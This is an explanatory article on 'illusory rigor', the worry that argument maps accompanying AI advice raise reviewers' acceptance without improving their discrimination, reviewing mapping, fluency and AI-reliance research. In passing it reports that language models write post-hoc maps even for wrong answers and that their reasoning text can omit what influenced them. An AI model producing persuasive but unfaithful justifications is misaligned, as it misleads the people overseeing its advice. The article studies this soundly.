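# Illusory rigor in argument maps that accompany AI advice

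## What an argument map is and how it comes to accompany AI advice

An argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against a claim. Its boxes, or nodes, hold statements, and the lines or arrows between them, called links, show which statements support or oppose others. Richard Whately recommended drawing an argument as a tree in his *Elements of Logic* of 1826, and the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore charted arguments in court cases early in the twentieth century. Maps stayed rare, probably because any change meant redrawing the page. Software removed that obstacle from the 1990s onward, and teachers of critical thinking took up the method.

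Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draw argument maps too. A model that recommends a course of action can lay out its reasons in a map as well as in prose. The reviewer, the person who must decide whether to accept the recommendation, can then inspect both. The map looks like careful work, but whether it helps the reviewer tell good advice from bad depends a good deal on what the arrows mean and who drew them.

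### The parts of a map

An argument map's conclusion is the statement that the whole map argues for, and its premises are the statements that bear on it. A support link runs from a premise to the statement it gives a reason for. An objection link runs from a statement to what it counts against, either another statement or the step between two statements. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these two kinds of objection with a wet lawn. Someone sees that the lawn is wet and concludes that it rained. A critic can attack the premise by answering that the lawn is dry, or accept the premise and attack the step from wet lawn to rain by answering that the sprinkler ran overnight. Argumentation theorists call the sprinkler answer an undercut.

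Premises can support a conclusion together or separately. Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* illustrates the first case with the textbook argument that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. Neither premise supports the conclusion alone, so they are co-premises of a single reason, and in the convention Twardy taught they share one arrow. Independent reasons each get their own arrow. The distinction matters because a reason gives no support if any of its co-premises fails, while the other independent reasons still stand. Confusing co-premises with independent reasons was the most common mistake among Twardy's students, including bright ones, and it persisted well into the semester.

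A statement can also be an intermediate conclusion, supported by statements below it and supporting one above it. Stacking intermediate conclusions makes a map deeper. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, count the claim at the top as a level, so a claim supported by a chain of three reasons has four levels.

The following example is invented. A ministry asks an AI system what to do about large training runs, the long computations through which developers build new AI models. The AI advises the ministry to license them, and supplies a map. At the top is a box with the advice. Below it stand four boxes in a row, each with the probability that the AI assigns to the statement inside:

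- Dangerous capabilities track training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a run (0.90).
- The ministry can measure compute (0.95).
- A license will hold back a model's release until tests are complete (0.80).
- Firms will not move their training abroad (0.55).

A bracket joins the four boxes, and one arrow runs from the bracket to the advice. This means the boxes are co-premises, and the case needs all of them. An accurate way of measuring compute, for example, does little for a ministry whose firms have left the country. The map has two levels and no intermediate conclusions. It does not cover whether the licensing office can hire enough qualified staff.

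### Why people want maps

A substantial argument is hard to follow in prose because a reason may appear three pages from the claim it supports, and the reader has to remember one while looking for the other. Twardy suggests that doubters try mapping any two-paragraph argument, which he estimates will take at least half an hour if they want to be sure of the result. He knew Hume's argument against necessary connection well but took over an hour to map it, having never asked himself whether its reasons formed a chain or supported the conclusion in parallel.

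When the statements are in separate boxes, people can disagree about one at a time. A ministry official might accept all the AI's claims about compute and dispute only the claim that firms will stay. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for professional work. It describes a lawyer who uses a chatbot to reconcile statutes, rulings and expert reports, and who must track by hand how each new document changes the case. The paper's system stores the argument as a diagram, with separate boxes for the evidence, the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant, and the conditions under which the claim may fail. Safety engineers had similar motives when they adopted assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

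These hopes about what a reader could do with a map are reasonable, but the evidence people have usually cited for them comes from a rather different activity.

### What students gain from building maps

In most of the research on argument maps, students draw them. Typically, a student reads a short text and maps the argument in it. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, says this can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers. He pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that tested students' critical thinking at the start and end. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), and about 0.85 in the fifteen courses that made mapping the central activity. For comparison, he cites 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general.

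Van Gelder developed the method, so his enthusiasm as its founder may have produced the results. To test this, Twardy took over the course at the University of Melbourne as an inexperienced outsider. By his own account he taught the first half poorly, but his first-year class still gained 0.72. A review chapter, *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, also reports that the largest improvements came mainly from courses built on computer-assisted mapping.

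These numbers need some discounting. Van Gelder concedes that nobody had run a large randomized trial, and a class tested twice without a control group will show some gain whatever the teacher does. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, which covered all kinds of critical-thinking teaching and found an average effect of 0.39 in studies that tested one group before and after, and 0.30 in true experiments. That gap is much smaller than the lead of the mapping courses, so study design alone probably does not explain the lead.

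It is harder to say how much the maps contributed. The successful courses also gave students a great deal of practice and feedback, and Twardy only suspects that mapping was the key. The controlled trials are small. In *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart divided 81 students among mapping, outlining and control groups, which allows mapping to be compared with another technique. In *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (2012), the same team compared a mapping course with no course, so any effect of mapping cannot be separated from the effect of being taught. Van der Brugge (2018) also questions the tests, arguing in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* that most critical-thinking tests fall short of psychometric standards and that even the reliable ones may measure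 little beyond intelligence or careful reading.

Even if the gains are real and the maps caused them, they would still come from building the maps. A student starting with a blank screen has to decide whether each statement is a co-premise of one reason or part of another, and Twardy points out that ordinary reading never forces that decision. The textbook chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* also attributes the benefit to the process of making the map. Someone who receives a finished map gets all those decisions already made, including any mistaken ones.

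The 2013 experiments by Dwyer and colleagues come closest to testing the position of someone who receives a map. In the first, 131 students spent ten minutes with a 30-statement argument about whether computers can think. About half read it as text and the rest as a finished map. The map readers remembered more, averaging 8.0 points out of 28 on a recall test in the lecture hall, against 5.8 for the text readers. The students then judged whether twelve of the statements supported or opposed the central claim, a test on which guessing would score 6. Map readers averaged about 6.6 out of 12 and text readers a little over 7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

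That result is striking because an argument map is meant to show support and opposition, but it should be interpreted cautiously. The students had received one lecture of training, expected a memory test, and answered without the map in front of them, whereas a reviewer would normally have it. Both groups also scored near chance, which makes a difference between them hard to detect. In a second experiment with 286 students, maps again led to better immediate recall, but the advantage was no longer significant a week later among the 199 who came back.

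In the third experiment, some students filled in twelve blank boxes on a partly completed map. They recalled far more than students who wrote a summary (9.4 points against 4.8, out of 24), but not significantly more than students who completed an ordinary indented outline, who averaged 7.8. Working through an ordered structure therefore seems to help memory, and the boxes and arrows may not be essential. Students in the three experiments never had to spot a bad argument, which is the reviewer's job.

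### How a language model produces a map

One way to make an argument map is to start from an existing text. In the system that Pirozelli and colleagues built, a language model first picks out the statements that belong to the argument and identifies the main conclusion. It then looks for statements that support or attack that conclusion, repeats the search for each statement it finds, and works downward until nothing remains to attach. The program offers each statement for attachment only once, so that no statement can support itself. Optional further steps sort co-premises from independent reasons, separate undercuts from other objections, and add premises that the text left unstated. The model writes these added premises, so when they are included, some boxes hold sentences that the original author never wrote.

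A map can also be made from an answer that has already been chosen. In the system built for the experiments in *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a question and a chosen answer, then writes a map that leads to that answer. *GRAPHIONALE* used the same method to make maps for answers known to be wrong. The instructions to the model also call for a separate arrow from every premise. In the licensing advice, that rule would replace the one shared arrow with four. If firms then moved abroad, a reader could easily think the advice had lost only one of several reasons, when in fact the whole argument would fail.

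A map of this sort is a justification written after the advice. Hippo, a prototype presented in *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead maps the text that many models generate before they answer, turning it into a tree that users can edit before they get the final response. But this text, the model's apparent working, is also an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which such text omitted factors that had influenced the answer, and offers an explanation. A model produces text in small pieces, and the text so far is all that passes from one step to the next. The text therefore has to contain whatever the next step needs, but it doesn't have to record how the model computed it. The paper compares this to a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program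 needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but nobody could tell from them how it did so.

The argument on a map can still be a good one. An official doesn't need to know anything about the inside of the AI to investigate whether the ministry can measure compute. But the official cannot infer from the map that the AI gave its advice because of these four premises, or that it would have advised something else if it had doubted one of them.

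A well-formed map does not guarantee a good argument either. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) separates faults that a simple program can detect with certainty, such as a link to a missing box or a circle of statements that support each other, from those that call for judgment, such as a premise that doesn't really support its conclusion or a map that doesn't fit the text it came from. The licensing map would pass every structural check. Many systems use another language model for all the checking. In the paper's test on 112 correct maps and several hundred with planted structural faults, a model caught nearly all the faults but also objected to 11 of the correct maps.

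In the system built by Vink and colleagues, the model can only propose changes to the working argument, and a person must accept each one before it is added. This gives back to the user some of the decisions that students make when they build a map themselves. The expert study included four professionals, too few to show whether people who accept proposals one by one scrutinize them more closely.

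### Overreliance and underreliance

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both are rates, and each has its own denominator:

- Overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice.
- Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice.

Wang and colleagues measure the same two quantities but call them over-trust and under-trust. Suppose a reviewer sees fifteen correct pieces of advice and five wrong ones. If she accepts four of the wrong ones, her overreliance is 80 percent. If she rejects three of the correct ones, her underreliance is 20 percent.

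Keeping the two rates separate matters because a single score can make a careless reviewer look good. Someone who accepted all twenty pieces of advice without reading them would decide correctly fifteen times, with an overreliance of 100 percent. Separate rates also make it possible to spot a change that merely makes people more willing to accept advice, since overreliance then rises while underreliance falls. Computing either rate requires knowing which advice was right, so experimenters tend to use puzzles and test questions with settled answers, but a ministry deciding on a licensing law has no settled answer to check against.

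## What counts as illusory rigor

Illusory rigor occurs when the form of an argument makes a reviewer more accepting of advice, or more confident, without making her correspondingly better at telling good advice from bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes explanations with this effect as "persuasive but not informative". Higher acceptance alone doesn't show illusory rigor, because a reviewer may accept more advice after seeing a map if it helps her understand the advice.

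The definition implies an experiment in which two groups of reviewers judge the same AI recommendations, some right and some wrong. One group reads the reasons for each recommendation as prose, and the other sees them as a map. If the map readers accept more of the wrong advice or are surer of their verdicts, but are no better at telling right advice from wrong, the map has produced illusory rigor.

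### Keeping the content fixed

The two groups must get the same reasons, which is hard to arrange. Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987) calls two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the information in the other. They are also computationally equivalent if the reader can draw the same conclusions from both as quickly and easily. A written description and a sketch of a problem about pulleys, weights and ropes can be informationally equivalent, but the sketch puts facts about the same rope side by side, so the solver searches less.

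The test for illusory rigor requires only that the map and the version it is compared with contain the same information. They don't have to be equally easy to use, because a map is supposed to be easier. If that ease helps reviewers catch bad advice, any extra acceptance the map gets is justified.

The equivalence between a map and its prose version is easy to break by accident. A map shows whether premises work jointly, which ordinary prose often leaves vague, so a fair prose version has to state it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) is a useful example of the design because the experimenters knew where every error was. They took 27 problems that a language model had solved correctly in each of six formats, such as plain steps, a plan with its execution, or a list of subproblems. They then planted one error in each of 42 solutions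 and asked people to find it. But the language model had written a separate solution for each format, so the wording and the steps varied along with the layout. A strict test would use the same statements in every layout.

The choice of outcome measure matters too. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and verbal explanations using a trust questionnaire. A questionnaire can detect an increase in trust, but trust may increase because people have learned when the system is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

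### Measuring discrimination and leaning

Let H be the share of right advice that reviewers accept, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. F is overreliance, and H is one minus underreliance. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, turns the two shares into two measures:

- Discrimination: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Leaning: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

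The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is. Her impressions of right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves, with right advice making a better impression on average. She accepts any advice whose impression is above her threshold. The distance between the two peaks is d', and a d' of zero means she cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. The position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, and a negative c means she leans towards acceptance.

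*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to people who take advice from AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same signal detection theory for human oversight, but treats the AI's error as the signal to detect, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged.

In an invented case, reviewers judge 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The table gives their results with prose and two possible results with a map.

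| Format | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Map that only persuades | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Map that helps reviewers check | 68 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.71 | −0.18 |

For prose, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d' is 0.78 and c is −0.14. The persuasive map raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice but leaves d' unchanged, which is illusory rigor. The map in the last row raises acceptance of right advice just as much, but its readers also catch more errors. We can't tell from a change in c whether reviewers lowered their standards or the map made everything look sounder, since both would produce the same H and F. The definition covers both explanations.

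Palod and colleagues use another measure, false trust, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. It would be 12.5 percent with prose (8 of 64) and 15 percent with the persuasive map (12 of 80). They point out that someone who rejected every answer would have the lowest false trust.

The formula for d' fails when a reviewer accepts all the wrong advice or none of it, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when each person sees only a handful of wrong items. Also, a small experiment that finds no significant change in d' has not shown that d' stayed the same. To establish illusory rigor, researchers need an estimate of the change in d' that is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement.

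Researchers also disagree about which decisions to count. Berger and colleagues count only those where the person's first judgment differed from the AI's, because someone who already agreed with the advice has not relied on it. In line with this, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people to decide alone before they see the advice. This gives cleaner data, but a reviewer who has just worked out her own answer may be less impressed by a map, so the procedure could weaken the effect under study.

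Reviewers' confidence should be assessed in the same way, because a map might make them more confident in every verdict, including the wrong ones, without changing any of them. More confident reviewers are less likely to ask for a second opinion.

### Faults that are not illusory rigor

Illusory rigor concerns only the additional acceptance an argument gains from being presented as a map. False premises and inferences that don't follow are faults in the argument's content. They remain when someone rewrites the map as prose, and they can mislead readers in any format.

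A map that misreports how the AI reached its advice has a different fault. Levy and colleagues warn that text resembling systematic deliberation can raise trust without justifying it, which comes close to illusory rigor. But Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's computation matters less than whether it helps a person verify the answer. The numerical weights of a large model, for example, would be a faithful explanation but almost useless to that person.

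Fok and Weld use a maze as an example of a useful explanation. An AI reports that a path to the exit exists and draws it. Finding the path might take a person a long time, but tracing it takes seconds, so the person has a good reason to be persuaded by the drawing. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the person knows that the explanation has failed, though another path may exist. An argument map could justifiably persuade an official in the same way if the official could look up its premises quickly, but policy advice is seldom so easy to check.

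*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes unwarranted trust, the concept closest to illusory rigor. It counts trust as warranted only if changing how trustworthy the AI is would change how much people trust it. Trust based on a model's polished interface fails this test because people would still trust the model if its predictions got worse. This test varies the AI's quality, whereas the test for illusory rigor varies the form of the advice. A good experiment varies both by presenting right and wrong advice each as prose and as a map.

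### Hard cases

Suppose a map is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but one premise is false and the advice is wrong. If map readers and prose readers accept the advice equally often, those who accept it have missed the false premise, but the map format did not cause the error. If 60 percent of map readers accept it and 40 percent of prose readers do, the format has made a difference. One such item still cannot establish illusory rigor, because the map may have improved readers' judgment of correct advice by as much.

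A bad map can also argue for a true conclusion, which Fok and Weld call being "right for the wrong reason". A reviewer who is persuaded by the map counts towards H, as a success. A reviewer who spots the bad inference and rejects the advice counts as underreliant, although she read the argument better. Because H and F record outcomes, careful reviewers would be penalized on a test set full of such maps. Asking reviewers to mark the faulty step as well as give a verdict would help.

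The clearest case of illusory rigor is an empty map, whose boxes only restate the advice in other words. It adds no information, so it gives no reason to accept the advice more readily. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes the work that introduced the idea, in which people noticed when they were given no reason but were sometimes satisfied with an uninformative one, especially when the inconvenience was small. An experiment would need to compare the advice alone, the advice with a restatement in a sentence, and the advice with the same restatement as a map to separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of being offered any reason at all.

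The most awkward case is a map that raises accuracy while making reviewers worse at catching errors, as the persuasive map in the table does. With prose, reviewers decide 68 of the 100 cases correctly, accepting 56 right recommendations and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With the map, they decide 76 correctly but catch only 8 of the 20 errors. The gain depends on most of the advice being right. If only half of it were right, the map would lower accuracy from 65 percent to 62.5 percent.

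This is still illusory rigor, though it may sometimes help. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is a better judge than the person. In the ten datasets they analyzed, people who initially disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, so a push towards acceptance could have helped. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two losses, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. A persuasive map can reduce the first without making anyone better at judging when to follow the AI.

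But a reviewer who accepted everything would be right 80 times out of 100, more often than one who used the map. If the aim is to get people to defer to a reliable system, its track record is a better reason to give them than a diagram. And if the reviewer is there to catch errors, accuracy is the wrong measure. In the example, a reviewer with the map accepts twelve more right recommendations and four more wrong ones, so the map does net harm whenever a wrong acceptance is more than three times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

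### The argument for the worry

None of this shows that argument maps do cause illusory rigor. The case for expecting it has four steps:

1. Reviewers read structure as a sign of care.
2. An AI can produce structure at little cost, whatever the quality of its reasons.
3. So structure loses its value as a sign.
4. Reviewers do not discount it enough.

If all four hold, maps will make reviewers more likely to accept advice, whether good or bad, for a reason unrelated to its quality.

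Reading structure as a sign of care made sense when people drew maps by hand, since a careful map took time and thought. The best objection is that structure also helps people find errors. In Larkin and Simon's account of search, a diagram can put everything needed for one inference in one place, where a gap is easier to notice. Users of *ReTrace* (2025), a system that turns a model's reasoning text into interactive diagrams, said the diagrams exposed inefficiencies and redundancies, but noticing that a model repeated itself is different from rejecting a wrong answer. Structure could also help reviewers find errors while giving an impression of care, in which case d' and F would rise together. To isolate the effect of appearance, researchers could compare proper maps with maps whose arrows they have shuffled to make them meaningless. If the shuffled maps increase acceptance by as much, and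 reviewers rate them as equally careful, reviewers are responding to appearance.

The claim that a map is weaker evidence of quality when it takes little effort to produce borrows from the economics of signaling, which began with Michael Spence in 1973. In his theory, an effort reveals quality because it is easier for people who have the quality. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on the platform Freelancer.com, where tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort and predicted whether the worker would complete it. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Maps may also be losing their value as evidence, but the fact that they are easy to produce doesn't prove it. Coherent maps might be harder for a model to build for wrong answers than for right ones, and the difference might be visible in the maps. The system of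 Wang and colleagues can write maps for wrong answers, but that doesn't show whether those maps are as good. To find out, researchers could have one model map many right and wrong answers, ask raters who don't know which is which to score the structure, and check whether the scores predict correctness.

A sign that anyone can buy may still be informative. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a labor market where workers can submit AI output as their own. When workers can buy such output but not sell their own, there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability, because the standard rises and the ablest workers meet it by their own effort. However, this result depends on each extra unit of output having a cost, and an AI can add another box to a map with very little computation. A more practical objection is that well-funded developers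 may make both better models and tidier maps. Tidiness would then help a reviewer judge which system to trust, but the reviewer has to judge individual recommendations, and tidiness would not show which of those are wrong. Settling whether tidiness is informative would take field data on whether better-structured maps accompany better advice, both across systems and within each one.

Reviewers may also learn to give less weight to polished writing when AI can produce it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite another study in which the link between cover-letter quality and callbacks halved after an AI writing tool arrived, while employers gave more weight to work histories.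 But employers find out whether the job got done, while a ministry that adopts a licensing law may never learn what would have happened without it. Learning also seems to be uneven. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, although AI writing tools are now common.

An experiment on whether reviewers learn to discount structure would give them a long series of mapped advice, tell only some reviewers which advice was right, and track how strongly structure sways each group over time. It would also need a standard for how much discounting is enough, based on how well structure actually predicts right advice. If structure predicts nothing, it deserves no weight, so a reviewer who has learned to give it half as much weight as before still gives it too much.

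## Whether a tidy or technical look makes an argument seem sounder

One reason to expect illusory rigor is the claim that reviewers read structure as a sign of care. Psychologists have tested two related ideas. People may believe a statement because it is easy to read, which would make a tidy map more convincing. They may also think better of an argument that includes scientific-looking material they can't assess, so a map could be more convincing if it looks technical. Both ideas became well known largely through a few experiments published between 1999 and 2014, not all of which have held up.

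### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy or hard it is to take in information. According to Schwarz (2023), the same feeling of ease contributes to judgments of both beauty and truth, even when the source of that ease is incidental.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colored type on a white background. Blue and red statements were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz suggested that an easy statement feels familiar, so readers suppose they have seen it before and that it is probably right.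 This is a sensible rule in ordinary life, since people probably meet a true statement more often than any one false alternative, but the color of the type has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

Making statements easier to read had a small effect on whether people judged them true, about 0.13 standard deviations, and that effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which color contrast made no difference to judgments of truth, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, as intended. After pooling their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

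*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) suggests why the color of type might matter so little. In the study, 264 people saw trivia statements in high or low contrast, and half the statements reworded something the participants had read earlier. Some participants rated how true each statement was on a six-point scale, and the others rated how pretty it looked. High contrast raised the average beauty rating from 3.44 to 4.44, but the truth rating only from 4.26 to 4.36. Repetition raised the truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52 and had no detectable effect on beauty. The pattern was much the same in a second experiment, in which 102 people learned which rating to give only after the statement had left the screen. People apparently consider whether the thing that makes a statement easy to process is relevant to the question, so a clean layout may mainly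 make a map look nice.

Repetition has a more robust effect on perceived truth than a tidy or technical look. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition increases perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. An AI that gives its advice in prose and then maps it makes the reviewer read each reason twice, in slightly different words. She might become more accepting because of this repetition, and the boxes and arrows might contribute nothing. An experiment that compares prose alone with prose plus a map can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the map's format unless the prose group also reads a summary.

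People can learn to stop treating ease of processing as a sign of truth, at least for a while. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach (2007) in which the high-contrast statements in a training phase were false and the low-contrast ones true. Participants learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from repetition. But the training gave them feedback on every answer, which officials don't get on policy advice.

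### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant facts about the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of the items, on the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain the mistake either.

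Adding a sentence about the brain to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and among 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class. Among 48 experts, the added sentence did not raise ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered ratings of good ones.

The effect of neuroscience language on ratings of explanations has been replicated. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five replications with 797 people in total. In these and the original data combined, neuroscience language raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people and found that a sentence about the brain raised ratings among people with little expertise, and that the gain shrank as expertise rose.

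The two sets of results differ on whether the addition makes readers worse at telling good explanations from bad, which matters for illusory rigor. An addition that raises the ratings of only bad explanations narrows the gap between good and bad, whereas one that raises both equally just makes readers more favorable overall. Weisberg and colleagues found that the gap narrowed, but Väth and colleagues found no significant narrowing. In a classroom version that Väth and colleagues ran with 887 students between 2008 and 2022, the brain sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. However, that version used only one finding, the curse of knowledge, and in the online study ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations.

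It's not clear that the appeal of neuroscience explanations has much to do with how they look. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone could not account for the appeal of neuroscience. Pictures don't account for it either, since Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe an experiment in which a brain image added nothing once the text mentioned the brain. A more promising idea is that people like explanations that refer to a more basic science, as neuroscience seems to be for psychology. An argument map has no obvious counterpart, because putting a premise in a box doesn't trace it to anything more basic.

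### Brain pictures, charts and an equation

The evidence that purely visual additions make an argument more convincing is weaker. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people agreed more with a news article when it included a picture of a brain. Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total. Participants read a BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans and rated how much they agreed that scans can serve as lie detectors. In the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. When all the data were pooled, the gain was 0.07 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little evidence that brain images have undue influence.

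Later experiments also failed to reproduce a finding that charts make claims more persuasive. In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) gave people a claim about a new drug, either as text alone or with a simple graph that repeated it. The claim was believed by 67 percent of those who read only the text and 97 percent of those who also saw the graph, according to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to reproduce this in four experiments with 623 people. Adding a chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. Journals have also retracted several of Wansink's other papers, which is a reason to be wary of the original study (Discover, *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*).

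Dragicevic and Jansen tested another explanation for the original result, that the chart helped people judge how well the drug worked. They found a small gain in understanding, larger than any gain in persuasion. Argument maps might also improve understanding more than they persuade.

The effect of an equation is harder to judge because the evidence comes from a single experiment. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation from an unrelated paper as a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which neither abstract otherwise mentioned. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The gain was 6.6 points among the 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social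 sciences and 13.9 among the 31 in fields such as education. The equation made no significant difference among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Participants who had read more research reports were no less influenced by the equation.

These studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Weisberg and colleagues asked how satisfying an explanation was and Eriksson asked about quality, while the studies of pictures and charts asked what people believed. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, which found a mild effect overall. With outliers excluded, the effect was about 0.28 standard deviations on ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding, but only 0.09 on whether people agreed with the conclusion.

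### Empty explanations and the feeling of understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands a mechanism better than one does. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) demonstrated it by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain them.

Irrelevant neuroscience can strengthen this illusion. In an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), adding it to a report of a study raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations. However, readers were no better at spotting a flaw in the study, and they found the report no more convincing. This suggests that false confidence can grow without any change in what people accept. The experiment is one of the few here that measured whether readers could find a fault.

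Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using AI explanations. Forty participants in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers used a display that showed how much each factor contributed to each of a model's predictions. They felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding. A reviewer looking at a finished argument map could also overestimate her understanding, because she doesn't have to reconstruct the argument and so may not discover which link she can't explain.

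Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested whether an AI's explanation needs any content to gain users' trust. Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real one, or a placebic one, which conveys no real information. Reported trust was similar for placebic and real explanations. However, each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a sizable difference.

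The neuroscience experiments offer better evidence on how readers judge empty explanations, since their bad explanations only restated the finding. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, people rated good explanations 0.89 on average and empty ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3. So readers do notice when an explanation is empty, but they are surprisingly lenient. Even some participants with years of academic experience gave empty explanations two or three points.

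### What carries over to maps

An argument map can look rigorous and still be hard to read. A cluttered map should make people less accepting if they trust what they read easily, but it might make them more accepting if, as Eriksson suspects, they are impressed by what they can't follow. Since one explanation or the other could fit any result, an experiment has to vary ease of reading and technical look separately. Researchers could draw the licensing map with a clean or cluttered layout, and with or without formal notation, while keeping the statements the same.

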